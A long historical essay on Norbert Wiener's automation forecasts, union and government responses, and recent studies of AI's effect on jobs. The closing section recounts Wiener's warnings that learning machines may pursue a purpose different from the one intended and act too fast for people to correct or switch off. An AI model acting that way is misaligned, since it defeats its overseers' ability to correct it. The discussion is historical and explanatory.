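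American farms had about 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and about 3 million in 1960. Earlier machines had not put horses out of work, and railways even created work for them carting goods to and from stations. Horses lost their work when motor vehicles could do nearly everything they did for less than the cost of their keep, and farmers could use the land that had grown their feed for something else. Leontief joked that farming might have gone differently if horses had had the vote. People can vote and can also own machines, but votes and shares bring in money by routes other than wages, so the comparison still holds for the price of labour.

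### Unemployment and factory jobs since 1950

The depression that Wiener forecast never came. The table gives yearly averages from US official statistics.

| Year | Unemployment rate | Factory jobs | Share of non-farm jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 5.3% | 14.0 million | 31% |
| 1979 | 5.8% | 19.4 million | 22% |
| 2000 | 4.0% | 17.3 million | 13% |
| 2010 | 9.6% | 11.5 million | 9% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | 12.9 million | 8% |

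Wiener was most clearly wrong about the first three decades. He expected demand for repetitive factory work to end abruptly, but factories added more than five million jobs. In August 1963, in the preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, he wrote that unemployment from automation was "no longer conjectural". The unemployment rate was 5.7 per cent that year and fell to 3.5 per cent by 1969, after a large tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War had raised demand. Factories kept automating throughout, so much of the unemployment that Wiener blamed on machines evidently came from weak demand.

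American factories lost almost six million jobs between 2000 and 2010, but Chinese competition and a deep recession account for much of that. To isolate the effect of machines, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared American regions whose industries had adopted robots at different rates. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about 0.4 per cent and the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Wiener was right about the direction of these effects, but he expected them to be far larger.

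Sinick concluded that Wiener's predictions looked naive in hindsight. Wiener had argued that employers would dismiss people whose work machines could do. Sinick thought this argument seemed strong, but that Wiener had relied on it alone and ignored the "equilibrating influences" that move workers into other jobs. Wiener could have asked why economists did not share his fears, or studied how earlier inventions had affected employment.

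Some commenters replied that history had not yet tested Wiener's claim, because machines had so far devalued mainly physical labour and the revolution that would devalue mental labour had hardly begun. They pointed out that Wiener's sentence about the average person took that revolution "as accomplished". Sinick answered that Wiener had approached trade unions at once, so he must have expected trouble soon. One commenter said he could find no timescale in Wiener's writings, but *The Human Use of Human Beings* gives the estimate of ten to twenty years. The commenters are right about the claim in *Cybernetics*, which is conditional, but Wiener's forecast of a depression had a rough date and proved wrong.

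The commenters also objected to the unemployment rate because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. One noted that the share of American men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5 per cent in 1950 to 70 per cent. Sinick replied that men now studied for longer and lived longer after retirement, and that more of their wives had jobs. The overall participation rate is consistent with his view. It was 61.8 per cent for both sexes in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), compared with about 59 per cent in 1950.

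Pay is a better test of a claim about the price of labour. Adjusted for consumer prices, the average hourly pay of American production workers peaked in the early 1970s and did not clearly pass that level until about 2020, while output per hour more than doubled. Other price indexes show some growth in pay, and economists also blame trade and the decline of unions for the stagnation. Ordinary labour kept its price for half a century but got little of the gain Simon had promised.

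A low unemployment rate can be a poor guide to the state of the labour market. In November 2026 the US rate fell to 4.0 per cent even though employers cut 6,000 jobs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the fall to people leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by a million in a year. Hourly wages had risen by 3 per cent over the year and prices by 3.7 per cent, so real pay fell. Factories, however, added 13,000 jobs, partly because of heavy investment in AI.

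### Young workers and AI

Language models now do much routine clerical work, so the commenters' excuse that the machines have not arrived is becoming less valid. The best-known study of the models' effect is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It followed millions of workers up to June 2026, using payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for many American employers. It compared occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks, such as software development and customer service, with those in which it can do fewer.

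They found no sign that AI was displacing workers across the whole economy. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment among their less exposed peers. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had put this relative decline at 16 per cent. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people; the number who left changed little. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI mostly to replace human tasks. Employment was flat or rising where they use it to assist workers. Base pay hardly changed, which is compatible with a ceiling on wages if firms are reluctant to cut pay and instead stop recruiting once the machine costs less than the going rate.

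Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and allowed for rising interest rates and remote work. They also listed weaknesses: the gap shrinks when they control for education, some of it began before generative AI, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. They therefore call their findings early descriptive indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the decline. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Chandar, in a separate study of national survey data in 2025, found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations.

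Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for the gap in public data. They used employers' records up to the end of 2025 to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. Employment of the younger workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16 per cent relative to the level expected from the other groups. In a household survey, the estimated fall was about 12 per cent, but it was only 2 per cent when they weighted each combination of occupation, state and month equally, and that smaller figure could easily be due to chance.

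They then applied the same method to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermaths, when no such AI existed, and found relative declines of about 15 and 18 per cent. Young people in these jobs evidently suffer in many kinds of downturn. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, but this time their employment seems to have risen slightly, though the estimate is too imprecise to be sure. Meng and Chen conclude that the public data are not enough to determine whether AI contributed to the recent decline.

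If employers were shutting young people out, unemployment among new graduates should rise. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in the summer of 2026, when that year's students entered the market. They compared people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education with the same group in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees, and found no spike. They also calculated a broader rate that included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. It was nearly two percentage points higher, but it had not risen significantly either.

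This contradicts the payroll study less than it seems to. A graduate who fails to get a programming job and works in a shop instead is missing from employment in exposed occupations but is not unemployed. The hot-dog example works the same way, but leaves out what the new job pays.

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that estimates how many white-collar jobs US firms never created. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. The number has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers acknowledge that high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Extending the earlier trend in a straight line is also an unreliable way to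 estimate how many jobs there would have been without AI.

### Other countries, and pay

European studies mostly find smaller effects. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations and linked their answers to monthly employment records up to December 2024. Most employers had adopted chatbots and workers said they were more productive, but earnings and hours did not change. The estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2 per cent. Firms had rearranged tasks, and some had added new ones, such as checking the AI's work. However, the records stop two years after ChatGPT's release, before AI agents that could complete long jobs alone were in common use.

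Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used later data from Norway, covering all private-sector employment up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1 per cent in the most exposed occupations and 0.3 per cent in the least exposed, which is hardly a difference. In France, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations. But fewer contracts were ending as well, and total employment at firms that used AI heavily was much the same as elsewhere. French employers seem to be keeping their existing staff and recruiting fewer beginners, as American ones are.

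Only one of these studies finds the fall in pay that Wiener expected. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people asked Anthropic's Claude to do. After 2023, real wage growth was 6.7 per cent lower in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid quarter of workers had a decline of 10.7 per cent, while the highest earners had no significant decline.

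That is the reverse of the payroll study, in which employment fell and base pay did not. Both could be right, since average pay in an occupation can fall while base rates stay the same if the mix of workers, their hours or their bonuses change. But nobody has shown that this explains the difference, and the wage data cover only a couple of years after 2023. It would be rash to treat the Apollo result as confirmation of Wiener until others find it with individual pay records.

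### Call centres

Few modern office jobs come closer to Wiener's routine judgment than call-centre work, since many agents follow a written script. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, from October 2026, estimates that the world's call centres employ 5.3 per cent fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. In the firm's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the latest eight, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

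The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment had kept pace with other office work until ChatGPT appeared. It then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely explanation. The timing alone does not prove that chatbots were responsible, but large operators are openly trying to save money with AI. The chief executive of TaskUs, one of these operators, has said that AI agents could cut customer support costs by 25 to 50 per cent.

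The Philippines, one of the industry's main centres, is still hiring. Its industry association counted 1.68 million workers in contact centres and related business services, 4 per cent more than before (Ayeng, 2026, *AI remains helpful to contact centers*). That category is wider than call centres, so telephone work might have fallen even though the total rose. Rich countries may also be sending the Philippines work they used to do themselves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that firms can trade labour across borders more easily when AI helps with language. An earlier study found that automatically translating eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5 per cent.

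The wage ceiling suggests another reason. Suppose an AI agent handles a call for 50 cents and a person handles six an hour. An employer will then pay the person at most $3 an hour, which is less than half the US federal minimum wage but more than the starting pay of many Philippine agents. The same AI would price an American out of the job but not a Filipino, at least until the cost per call fell further.

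Most people who leave call centres in middle-income countries do find other work, as the economists would expect. But only 10.8 per cent of those who move get into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay is 7 to 13 per cent higher. Half go to other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money.

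## Unions, managers and government: who should manage the change

Wiener did not trust the market to look after people whose labour no one would pay for. His remedy in *Cybernetics*, in the passage that Radical Notes reprints, was "a society based on human values other than buying or selling". He expected that building it would take planning and struggle, and he hoped the struggle would be one of ideas. He did not explain who would own the automatic factories or how people without wages would get a share of their output. He thought it his duty to warn the trade unions, because the future of labour was their business.

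### The approach to the unions

By 1947, when he wrote that passage, Wiener had spoken to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations (CIO), a federation of American industrial unions. They gave him an intelligent and sympathetic hearing, but neither he nor they could get any further. They shared his impression that union leaders knew all about wage disputes and the work of shop stewards but were "totally unprepared" for the larger political, technical and economic questions on which the existence of labour depended. Wiener attributed this to their careers, since a workman who became an official went from one exacting job to another with no chance of broader training. People who already had such training seldom wanted to work for a union, and the unions were not eager to have them.

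Here Wiener himself connected automation with broad education, although he was writing about union officials, not schools. His complaint was too sweeping. Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers (UAW), had been a toolmaker, but he had also taken college classes and worked in a Soviet car factory. During a strike in 1945–46 he demanded that General Motors raise wages without raising the price of its cars, and open its books to show whether it could afford to. Wiener seems to have recognised that Reuther was different, because he told him that the newer labour leaders had largely got beyond "the point of view of the shop".

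In a letter of 13 August 1949, Wiener told UAW president Walter Reuther that a leading industrial corporation had asked him whether it should start making automatic control equipment (Wiener, 1949). He would have advised it to build a small, cheap computer of the kind that would run his automatic factory. Manufacturers could mass-produce the computer, he wrote, and it would lead to "the factory without employees". He had turned the company down because he thought that, under industry as it then stood, the resulting unemployment could only be disastrous.

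Wiener thought refusing was not enough, since the method was so obvious that somebody else would soon suggest it. He asked Reuther to take the threat seriously enough to form a policy, and offered to support either of two loyally and without payment. The union could "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and putting the profits into an organisation that worked for the benefit of labour. Or it could decide that the ideas should be suppressed. If Reuther was not interested, Wiener would probably have to look for an industrial group with an honest labour policy, but he knew of none that was both honest enough to trust and strong enough to keep control of the results.

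It is odd that Wiener offered to suppress the work, since he had written in *Cybernetics* that suppression would only leave it to the most irresponsible engineers. He also warned Reuther that his own silence would not stop others from speaking. Perhaps he wanted to leave the choice to the people whose jobs were at stake.

Having a union make the machines was a more practical plan than creating a society not based on buying and selling. But Wiener himself had described the machines as cheap and the idea behind them as obvious, so competitors would copy them. Suppose a controller costs $5,000 to build and saves a factory $20,000 a year in wages. A union that was the only seller could charge several times the cost. Once rivals appeared, the price would fall towards $5,000, and most of the savings would go to the factory's owners or its customers. To keep the savings for labour, the union would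 have needed strong patents or its own car plants. It would also have been selling machines that put its members out of work.

Portside's *Why trade unions should fund automation* (2018) interprets Wiener as suggesting a robot tax, but he proposed that labour should earn profits. The article itself proposes that unions try to steer automation. That would avoid the problem of profits, since a union could pay for designs that made its members' work easier even if the designs earned it no money.

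Reuther telegraphed within days that he was deeply interested and would like to meet once the union had finished negotiating with Ford. The historian David Noble includes the exchange as an appendix to *Progress without People* (1995), and the Reuther Library in Detroit has copies. But the UAW never went into the business of making automatic machines. A paper that Sinick quotes in *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment* concludes that Wiener's efforts never produced the coordinated planning he wanted. One of Sinick's commenters objected that Wiener had hardly tried, since he seemed to have done little more than write to a few union officials and had not lobbied politicians.

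Reuther preferred to bargain. That autumn he won pensions from Ford, and in May 1950 he signed a five-year contract with General Motors. To give workers a share of rising productivity, the contract raised hourly pay by four cents every year, on top of cost-of-living adjustments. In return, the union accepted that producing more with the same human effort was a good aim. It would negotiate over the proceeds from machines that managers chose.

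Some workers wanted a say in the machines themselves. According to a rank-and-file account from 1960 in the Marxists Internet Archive, when Ford workers walked out over automation in 1954, Reuther told them they must not fight progress. By the same account, John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, took the same attitude towards the automatic coal miner, and neither man had asked workers how automation looked from the production line.

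### Dinner with the managers

The Society for the Advancement of Management gave a dinner in Manhattan with Wiener as guest of honour. It must have taken place after February 1950, when Remington Rand bought the company developing the Univac computer. It was probably before mid-December, when President Truman declared a national emergency, because one speaker treated such an emergency as a possibility. According to Time, Wiener repeated his warning that a war would speed up automation, and added that soldiers would not get their jobs back afterwards because the machines were cheaper. Nobody laughed, though businessmen had once dismissed him as an alarmist.

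A vice-president of Remington Rand said that Univac could compute the payroll for 10,000 people in 40 minutes, using one magnetic tape with each employee's wage rate, tax status and deductions and another with the hours each had worked. He did not say how many clerks it would replace. He was confident that his company had not built a Frankenstein's monster, arguing that every new tool in history had brought some ultimate good and that people had always accepted new tools gradually.

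A slow change can still ruin people. Britain had more than 200,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and very few by the 1860s. The power loom took decades to replace them, and their pay kept falling for much of that time. The vice-president's argument answers Wiener's fear of a sudden crash but not his fear that labour would lose its value.

Luther Gulick, president of the Institute of Public Administration, was less confident. He estimated that the new machines could replace 78.4 per cent of the men in factories with more than 100 employees, and 16.5 per cent of white-collar staff. He expected them to replace about 7.5 million workers within ten years, or more if an emergency sped up the change. He wanted both management and government to prepare, so that a large part of the population would not end up "without support or function".

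In 1960 American factories employed about 15.4 million people, 1.4 million more than in 1950. Clerical jobs had grown by more than two million, despite the arrival of the Univac computer. About 3.9 million people were unemployed nationwide, roughly half the number Gulick had expected machines to replace.

These totals do not quite settle the matter, because a worker replaced by a machine may find another job in the same plant. Losses of factory jobs are a closer test. The social scientist Donald Michael reported in *Cybernation* (1962) that, according to unions, manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. At that rate, it would lose 2.5 million in ten years, a third of Gulick's figure, and recessions caused some of the reported losses. Gulick's precise percentages describe what he thought machines could do, but like Wiener, he was wrong about how quickly firms would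 buy them.

### The edition of 1954

In August 1950, just after *The Human Use of Human Beings* appeared, Wiener told the Brooklyn Daily Eagle that Moscow and the mechanical brains might together drive the United States into a "decade or more of ruin and despair", according to Afflictor. He ended the second edition's chapter on the automatic factory by saying that he no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". He had since taken part in two big meetings with representatives of management, one of which may have been the Manhattan dinner. He wrote that many of those present understood the dangers and accepted that managers ought to use the machines to increase people's leisure and enrich their spiritual life, and not merely to make a profit.

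However, he did not take back his forecast of a depression, which people had thought overblown when the first edition appeared, according to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2015). In the 1954 chapter, the new paragraph adds a few lines of reassurance directly after the forecast. He also kept his criticism of profit-seeking industrialists.

The publisher and Wiener made further changes outside that chapter. Steve Heims, who compared the two editions for the 1989 reprint, points out that Wiener had originally devoted the book to a protest against the "inhuman use of human beings", especially in organisations where all orders come from above and nothing comes back. In the second edition's preface, the theme is instead the influence of the physicist Willard Gibbs's statistical view of the world. Most of the political attack at the end of the book was also cut. There Wiener had accused soldiers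 and "merchant princes" of copying Soviet propaganda methods, called the FBI a political censor, and written that communism deserved respect for insisting on the dignity and rights of the worker.

Heims connects these cuts with the politics of 1954, when anti-communist investigations were at their height and the government declared that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the building of the atomic bomb, was a security risk. He is not surprised that a publisher would prefer to play down the misuse of technology for profit at such a time. Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India, his autobiography and several pieces of research, and Heims believes he took little interest in the revision, though he must have agreed to it.

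The two explanations cover different changes. Conversations with managers could have made Wiener more hopeful about automation, but they don't explain why a paragraph about the FBI was deleted. Heims's account fits the deletions better, although he infers the publisher's motive from the political climate and cites no letter or editorial note. Wiener's optimism did not last, and by 1963 he was writing that automation had already caused unemployment.

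### Bargaining and the hearings of 1955

By then the UAW had a policy on automation. It presented a report on the subject to its own conference on 12 and 13 November 1954, according to the catalogue EconBiz. *Automation*, Harold Robins's 1955 article in the Trotskyist journal *Fourth International*, quoted the report's forecast that one man would do the work of at least five. One of the report's examples was a line where two workers assembled 1,000 radios a day, a job that had taken 200 workers by hand. The union wanted companies and the government to retrain displaced workers, and all workers to share equally in the gains from productivity. Its main demand was a guaranteed annual wage, which would oblige employers to support people they laid off.

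Reuther argued that such a wage would also protect the economy by maintaining a "stabilized reservoir of purchasing power" during the transition. This addresses Wiener's concern that firms might ruin their own markets by automating. *The CIO Faces Automation*, an article in the magazine *Dissent*, objected that a national reserve of $8.6 billion would replace only a very small part of the income lost in long or widespread unemployment.

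Robins thought the programme protected the wrong people. If four workers in five lost their jobs, they would not benefit from raises for the fifth, and a year's guaranteed pay would amount to severance pay. The union would also lose members, and with them the strength to win anything. He wanted a much shorter working week and a labour party, because no single union could bargain over a problem that affected the whole economy. In June 1955 Ford agreed to a reduced version of the guarantee. It would pay into a fund that, together with state benefits, gave laid-off workers 60 to 65 per cent of their take-home pay for up to 26 weeks.

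Early that year Reuther, who now also led the CIO, had told Congress's Joint Committee on the Economic Report that without planning the country would drift into mass unemployment and "catastrophic depression", much as Wiener had predicted. Time's *Automation* reported his example of an engine-block line on which 41 workers did what had once taken 117. To keep all 117 workers on that line, the plant would have had to sell almost three times as many engines.

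The next day Benjamin Fairless, the chairman of US Steel, told a meeting in Johnstown, Pennsylvania, that such fears were silly. Time quoted him as saying that if car makers still used the tools of 1908, a 1955 car would cost more than $65,000, hardly anyone would buy one, and there would be few jobs in Detroit, the oilfields and the tyre factories. Fairless was right that cheap cars had created an enormous industry. But almost nobody had a car in 1908, and most American families had one by 1955, so a further fall in price could not enlarge the market nearly as much.

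In October a subcommittee of the same body held hearings on automation alone. It concluded that automation called for no major new law. It recommended that employers treat retraining as a cost of automation, that schools produce more scientists and technicians, and that the government keep employment high, as the Employment Act of 1946 already required. The advice suited the boom of 1955, but the subcommittee proposed no right to retraining for displaced workers and did not say who would make employers pay for it.

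People in these debates often used the word "automation" for different kinds of machines. The Mueller Archive's *Against Automation* explains that Ford set up its Automation Department in 1947 to move parts automatically between operations, using timers, switches and relays. No computer ran the plant. But Reuther also told the subcommittee, in testimony that Michael quotes, about a lathe that measured each part, corrected for wear and replaced its own worn tools, which is feedback in Wiener's sense. Jason Resnikoff (2022), in *Labor's End*, goes further and treats automation as an ideology that industry used to conceal how much harder people had to work.

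Where computers did arrive early, they weakened the unions' bargaining power. Noble reports in *Forces of Production* that oil refineries had 113,800 production workers in 1947 and 112,500 in 1957, but only 81,900 in 1964. When the refinery workers' union struck, companies found that supervisors could run the plants without the strikers. A strike that began at American Oil in 1959 failed after half a year. During a strike in 1962, Shell's Houston refinery ran at almost full capacity, and the union had to accept the loss of 433 jobs. At a refinery in Baytown, Texas, 38 per cent of the workers who lost their jobs became long-term unemployed.

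In 1960 Harry Bridges, the leader of the West Coast longshoremen, agreed to let shipping companies mechanise freely in return for guarantees for the existing men, early retirement and death benefits. The deal worked well for the men already on the docks, but young people who might have followed them got nothing. In *Adapt or Resist?* (2022), Adam Parker compares two American cases from 1950 to 1975 and argues that whether a union accommodates or opposes automation depends on how varied its members' occupations are.

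### Michael's *Cybernation*

Michael wrote *Cybernation* for the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a research centre in California, and invented the word to cover both automation and computers. He thought the machines would threaten service workers and middle managers as well as factory hands. The Census Bureau, for instance, had needed 4,100 statisticians for its tabulations in 1950 and only 50 in 1960. He expected that within two decades machines would think as well as most people in middle-level jobs that required thinking.

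Michael observed that the main effect of cybernation is "not to hire rather than to fire". The consequences are therefore late, scattered and easy to blame on something else, so the equipment is already in place by the time a government notices them. The young suffer most. Michael cited a Labor Department estimate that 26 million adolescents would look for work in the 1960s, and he expected 30 per cent of them to leave high school early. American payroll figures for 2026 show a similar pattern.

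He found most of the usual remedies inadequate. Retraining helped some office workers, but two-thirds of Michigan's unemployed had not finished high school, and a new retraining scheme in California drew only 100 applicants in six months. Even those who finished a course might find no job. A shorter week at the same pay would not help people whose tasks had disappeared, because there would be no work left to share. Earlier retirement would leave more old people with nothing to do.

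Michael took public works more seriously, since the country had plenty that needed doing. But they would require continuous central planning, and he pointed out that businessmen who automated in the name of free enterprise might leave a large part of the population on the government's payroll.

Wiener hoped leisure would let people develop fully, but was not sure they would use it well. Michael thought the outcome would depend on people's income and schooling, and expected four groups to emerge during the transition.

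| Group | What Michael expected |
|---|---|
| The unemployed | Television, gossip and odd jobs at home; perhaps radical politics |
| Low-paid workers on short hours | A second job if they could find one; otherwise boredom and frustration |
| Well-paid skilled and professional workers on short hours | Learning, teaching, crafts and community work |
| Overworked professionals and executives | Little more free time than before |

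Michael considered low-paid workers on short hours the real problem of leisure, because they would have free time but lack the money and education to use it well. He thought schools would have to prepare children for leisure as well as work, and planners would have to look five, ten and twenty years ahead to decide which skills and attitudes to teach. He admitted that nobody knew how to do this, and that he had no evidence that most people could be educated to take part fully in such a world. His plan also gave officials a worrying amount of power to decide what children should want.

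He also could not find anyone fit to take charge. Federal regulators had seldom used their powers vigorously. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down would break the antitrust laws, and automation was weakening the unions that might have pressured them. He ruled out a moratorium because American science depended on computers, as did American trade with competitors who were also automating. He still thought some sort of control was necessary, but it would take more national planning than Americans had ever accepted.

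Two months after the pamphlet appeared, Congress passed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining nationwide. The mass leisure never came, and American factory workers still work about 40 hours a week, as they did in 1962. Michael had assumed that there would be less work and that someone would share it out, but spending kept growing and so did the demand for labour.

### An income without a job

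By 1963 the United States had 20,000 computers, according to Commentary's *Automation and the State*, and unemployment had been above 5 per cent for six years. On 22 March 1964, four days after Wiener died, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Johnson a memorandum. Its signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and James Boggs, a Detroit car worker. The three revolutions were in cybernation, weapons and human rights, but most of the memorandum was about cybernation.

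"The Triple Revolution" argued that the American economy distributed income mainly through jobs, and that machines were breaking this arrangement because factories could make more while fewer people earned the money to buy the goods. It proposed that the government guarantee every individual and family an adequate income as a right. During the transition, the government should also build housing and public transport and train an extra 100,000 teachers a year. The signers hoped that people who no longer had to sell their labour would spend more of their time teaching and learning. Their proposals, sent to the White House, were a concrete version of the society Wiener had asked for, one with values other than buying and selling.

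The signers named no amount, and the cost would have depended heavily on how the payments were designed. Paying $3,000 to each of the country's 48 million or so families, about the minimum the government then thought a family could live on, would have cost $144 billion a year, more than the whole federal budget. Raising only poor families to that level would have cost about $11 billion, but a low-paid worker would then have gained nothing by working, because each dollar he earned would have reduced his grant by a dollar. That would matter little if machines did nearly all the work, but in 1964 they did not, and within two years unemployment had fallen below 4 per cent.

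### The national commission

Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, and Johnson's appointees included Reuther, Thomas Watson Jr of IBM and the economist Robert Solow. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), rejected the memorandum's diagnosis. The commissioners held that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", and they blamed the high unemployment since the Korean War on weak demand. Output per hour had been growing by about 3 per cent a year since 1947, faster than before the war but not fast enough to transform the economy.

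They compared growth rates. Suppose output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year, the labour force grows by 2 per cent, and hours stay the same. Production must then grow by about 5 per cent to stop unemployment from rising. If people and firms buy only 3 per cent more, employers need no extra workers, and about 2 per cent of the labour force joins the unemployed each year. The machines are the same in both cases and only demand differs, so a government can prevent the unemployment by cutting taxes or spending more. This works only while machines need people to work with them, and Simon's optimism depended on the same condition.

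The commissioners saw no emergency, but they still proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, beginning with 500,000 public service jobs, and that Congress consider a minimum income for all families. They also wanted free public education to last fourteen years instead of twelve, with extra help for poor children and opportunities for adults to return. In a study for the commission, the economists Juanita Kreps and Joseph Spengler calculated that Americans could cut the working week to 22 hours by 1985 if they chose to take all future growth as free time, but Americans took most of it as income.

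Reuther and the commission's other union members agreed with most of the proposals but complained that the report lacked urgency. They had a point, since overall economic growth did not guarantee an income for a refinery worker laid off in his fifties. Congress never created the guaranteed jobs or the general minimum income. Low unemployment made them seem less urgent, and the money was going to the war in Vietnam. According to the paper that Sinick quotes, 160,000 UAW members lost their jobs to automation in the 1960s. Even so, the union's membership peaked at about 1.5 million in 1979, before imports and newer machines reduced it.

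### Docks, video games and a senator's plan

Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts faced the same choice as Bridges but decided differently. In February 2025 they ratified a six-year contract that raises wages by about 62 per cent and rules out full automation. Port operators may still introduce other labour-saving equipment, but only if they protect union jobs. The dockworkers could insist on this because ships have to unload somewhere and they had closed the ports for three days the previous October. Few call-centre workers could insist on such terms, since an employer can send the calls to another country or to a chatbot.

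Video-game performers addressed the weakness that had defeated the refinery workers. The agreement that their union, SAG-AFTRA, ratified in July 2025 requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of them. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which prevents studios from using their replicas to make new material. This right gives less protection against synthetic voices that copy no particular person.

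Bernie Sanders, the senator from Vermont, wants the government to act for workers in general. In October 2025 his committee staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. They had asked ChatGPT to judge how much of the work in each occupation machines could do, so their figure has the same weakness as Gulick's. It is based on what machines may be able to do, not on what employers will pay for. The staff recommended a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and a tax on robots. They also wanted large companies to give employees at least a fifth of their stock.

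The last proposal comes closest to what Wiener offered Reuther, because workers would receive profits from the machines as well as wages. It also avoids the difficulty of founding a company, which the UAW would have faced, because workers would get shares in existing ones. But it would help only people who still had an employer, so a graduate whom no firm had hired would get no shares.

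## Machines that do what they are told: know-how and know-what

Wiener suggested to Reuther that the car workers' union build and own automatic factories. The union would still have had to tell the machines what to do, which Wiener thought was harder than it looked. An automatic machine works towards the purpose people have given it, which may differ from the one they had in mind. The faster and more capable the machine is, the more harm that difference can do.

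### The unpublished essay

Wiener wrote about this for the general public in 1949, the year of his letter to Reuther. Lester Markel, the Sunday editor of *The New York Times*, had asked him what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. According to *In 1949, He Imagined an Age of Robots* (Markoff, 2013), Markel was dissatisfied with the draft and asked for another. In August an editor in his department wanted the first draft again, to combine it with the second. Wiener was travelling in Mexico and the paper was in his office at MIT, so he abandoned the article. The later draft lay in MIT's archives until December 2012, when Anders Fernstedt, an independent scholar, found it. The *Times* printed excerpts in May 2013. MIT labels its typescript of *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) "version 3", so there may have been a draft that Markoff does not mention.

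Much of the essay explains computers and the automatic factory. Wiener then warned that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a dried paw grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200 but does not think to add that his son should live. A man from the factory where the son works then brings him exactly that sum as compensation for the son's death in the machinery. The parents wish their son back, hear his ghost knocking in the night, and use the last wish to send it away.

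The essay illustrates a different danger with a genie that will not willingly go back into its bottle. A machine that learns changes its own behaviour, so Wiener thought that giving it more independence also increased the "possible defiance of our wishes".

In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener distinguished between these dangers. A decision-making machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally, like the monkey's paw, but people can examine its rules before they rely on it. A learning machine is like the genie, because its decisions need not be the ones they would have made. In his example, a chess machine can learn only better tactics if its builders fix the rules of chess as constraints, but without those constraints it may turn "without notice" into a machine that does something else entirely.

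### The argument of 1960

Wiener developed the argument more fully in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the popular belief that people can always control a machine because nothing can come out of it that they have not put in. His main evidence was a program that played checkers.

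Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written the checkers program. A simple program of this kind scores each legal move on features such as pieces won and freedom to move, multiplies each feature by a weight, and plays the move with the highest total. Suppose a piece counts 3 and each available move counts 1. A capture that leaves two fewer moves available then scores 3 − 2 = 1, which beats a quiet move that scores 0. A learning program also periodically reviews past games to work out which weights fit the wins better than the losses. If it raises the weight on available moves to 2, the same capture scores 3 − 4 = −1, and the program plays the quiet move instead. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of this, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. The programmer had chosen the features but not the final weights, and he could not predict the play.

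Wiener accepted that people can probably understand any machine they build, given enough time, but he objected that they may not understand it until it has finished its task. An off switch does not help if they do not know they should use it. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are healthy but who falls because his nerves do not signal where his limbs are.

Speed and surprising tactics do no harm if the machine has the right purpose, but they prevent people from correcting a wrong one in the usual way. People seldom know exactly what they want when they start, and Wiener explained in *God and Golem, Inc.* that they normally manage by comparing results with expectations as they go and turning back if necessary. When a machine is too fast for that, they have to get the purpose right beforehand, or they may find that they have given the machine what he called "a colorful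 imitation" of what they wanted.

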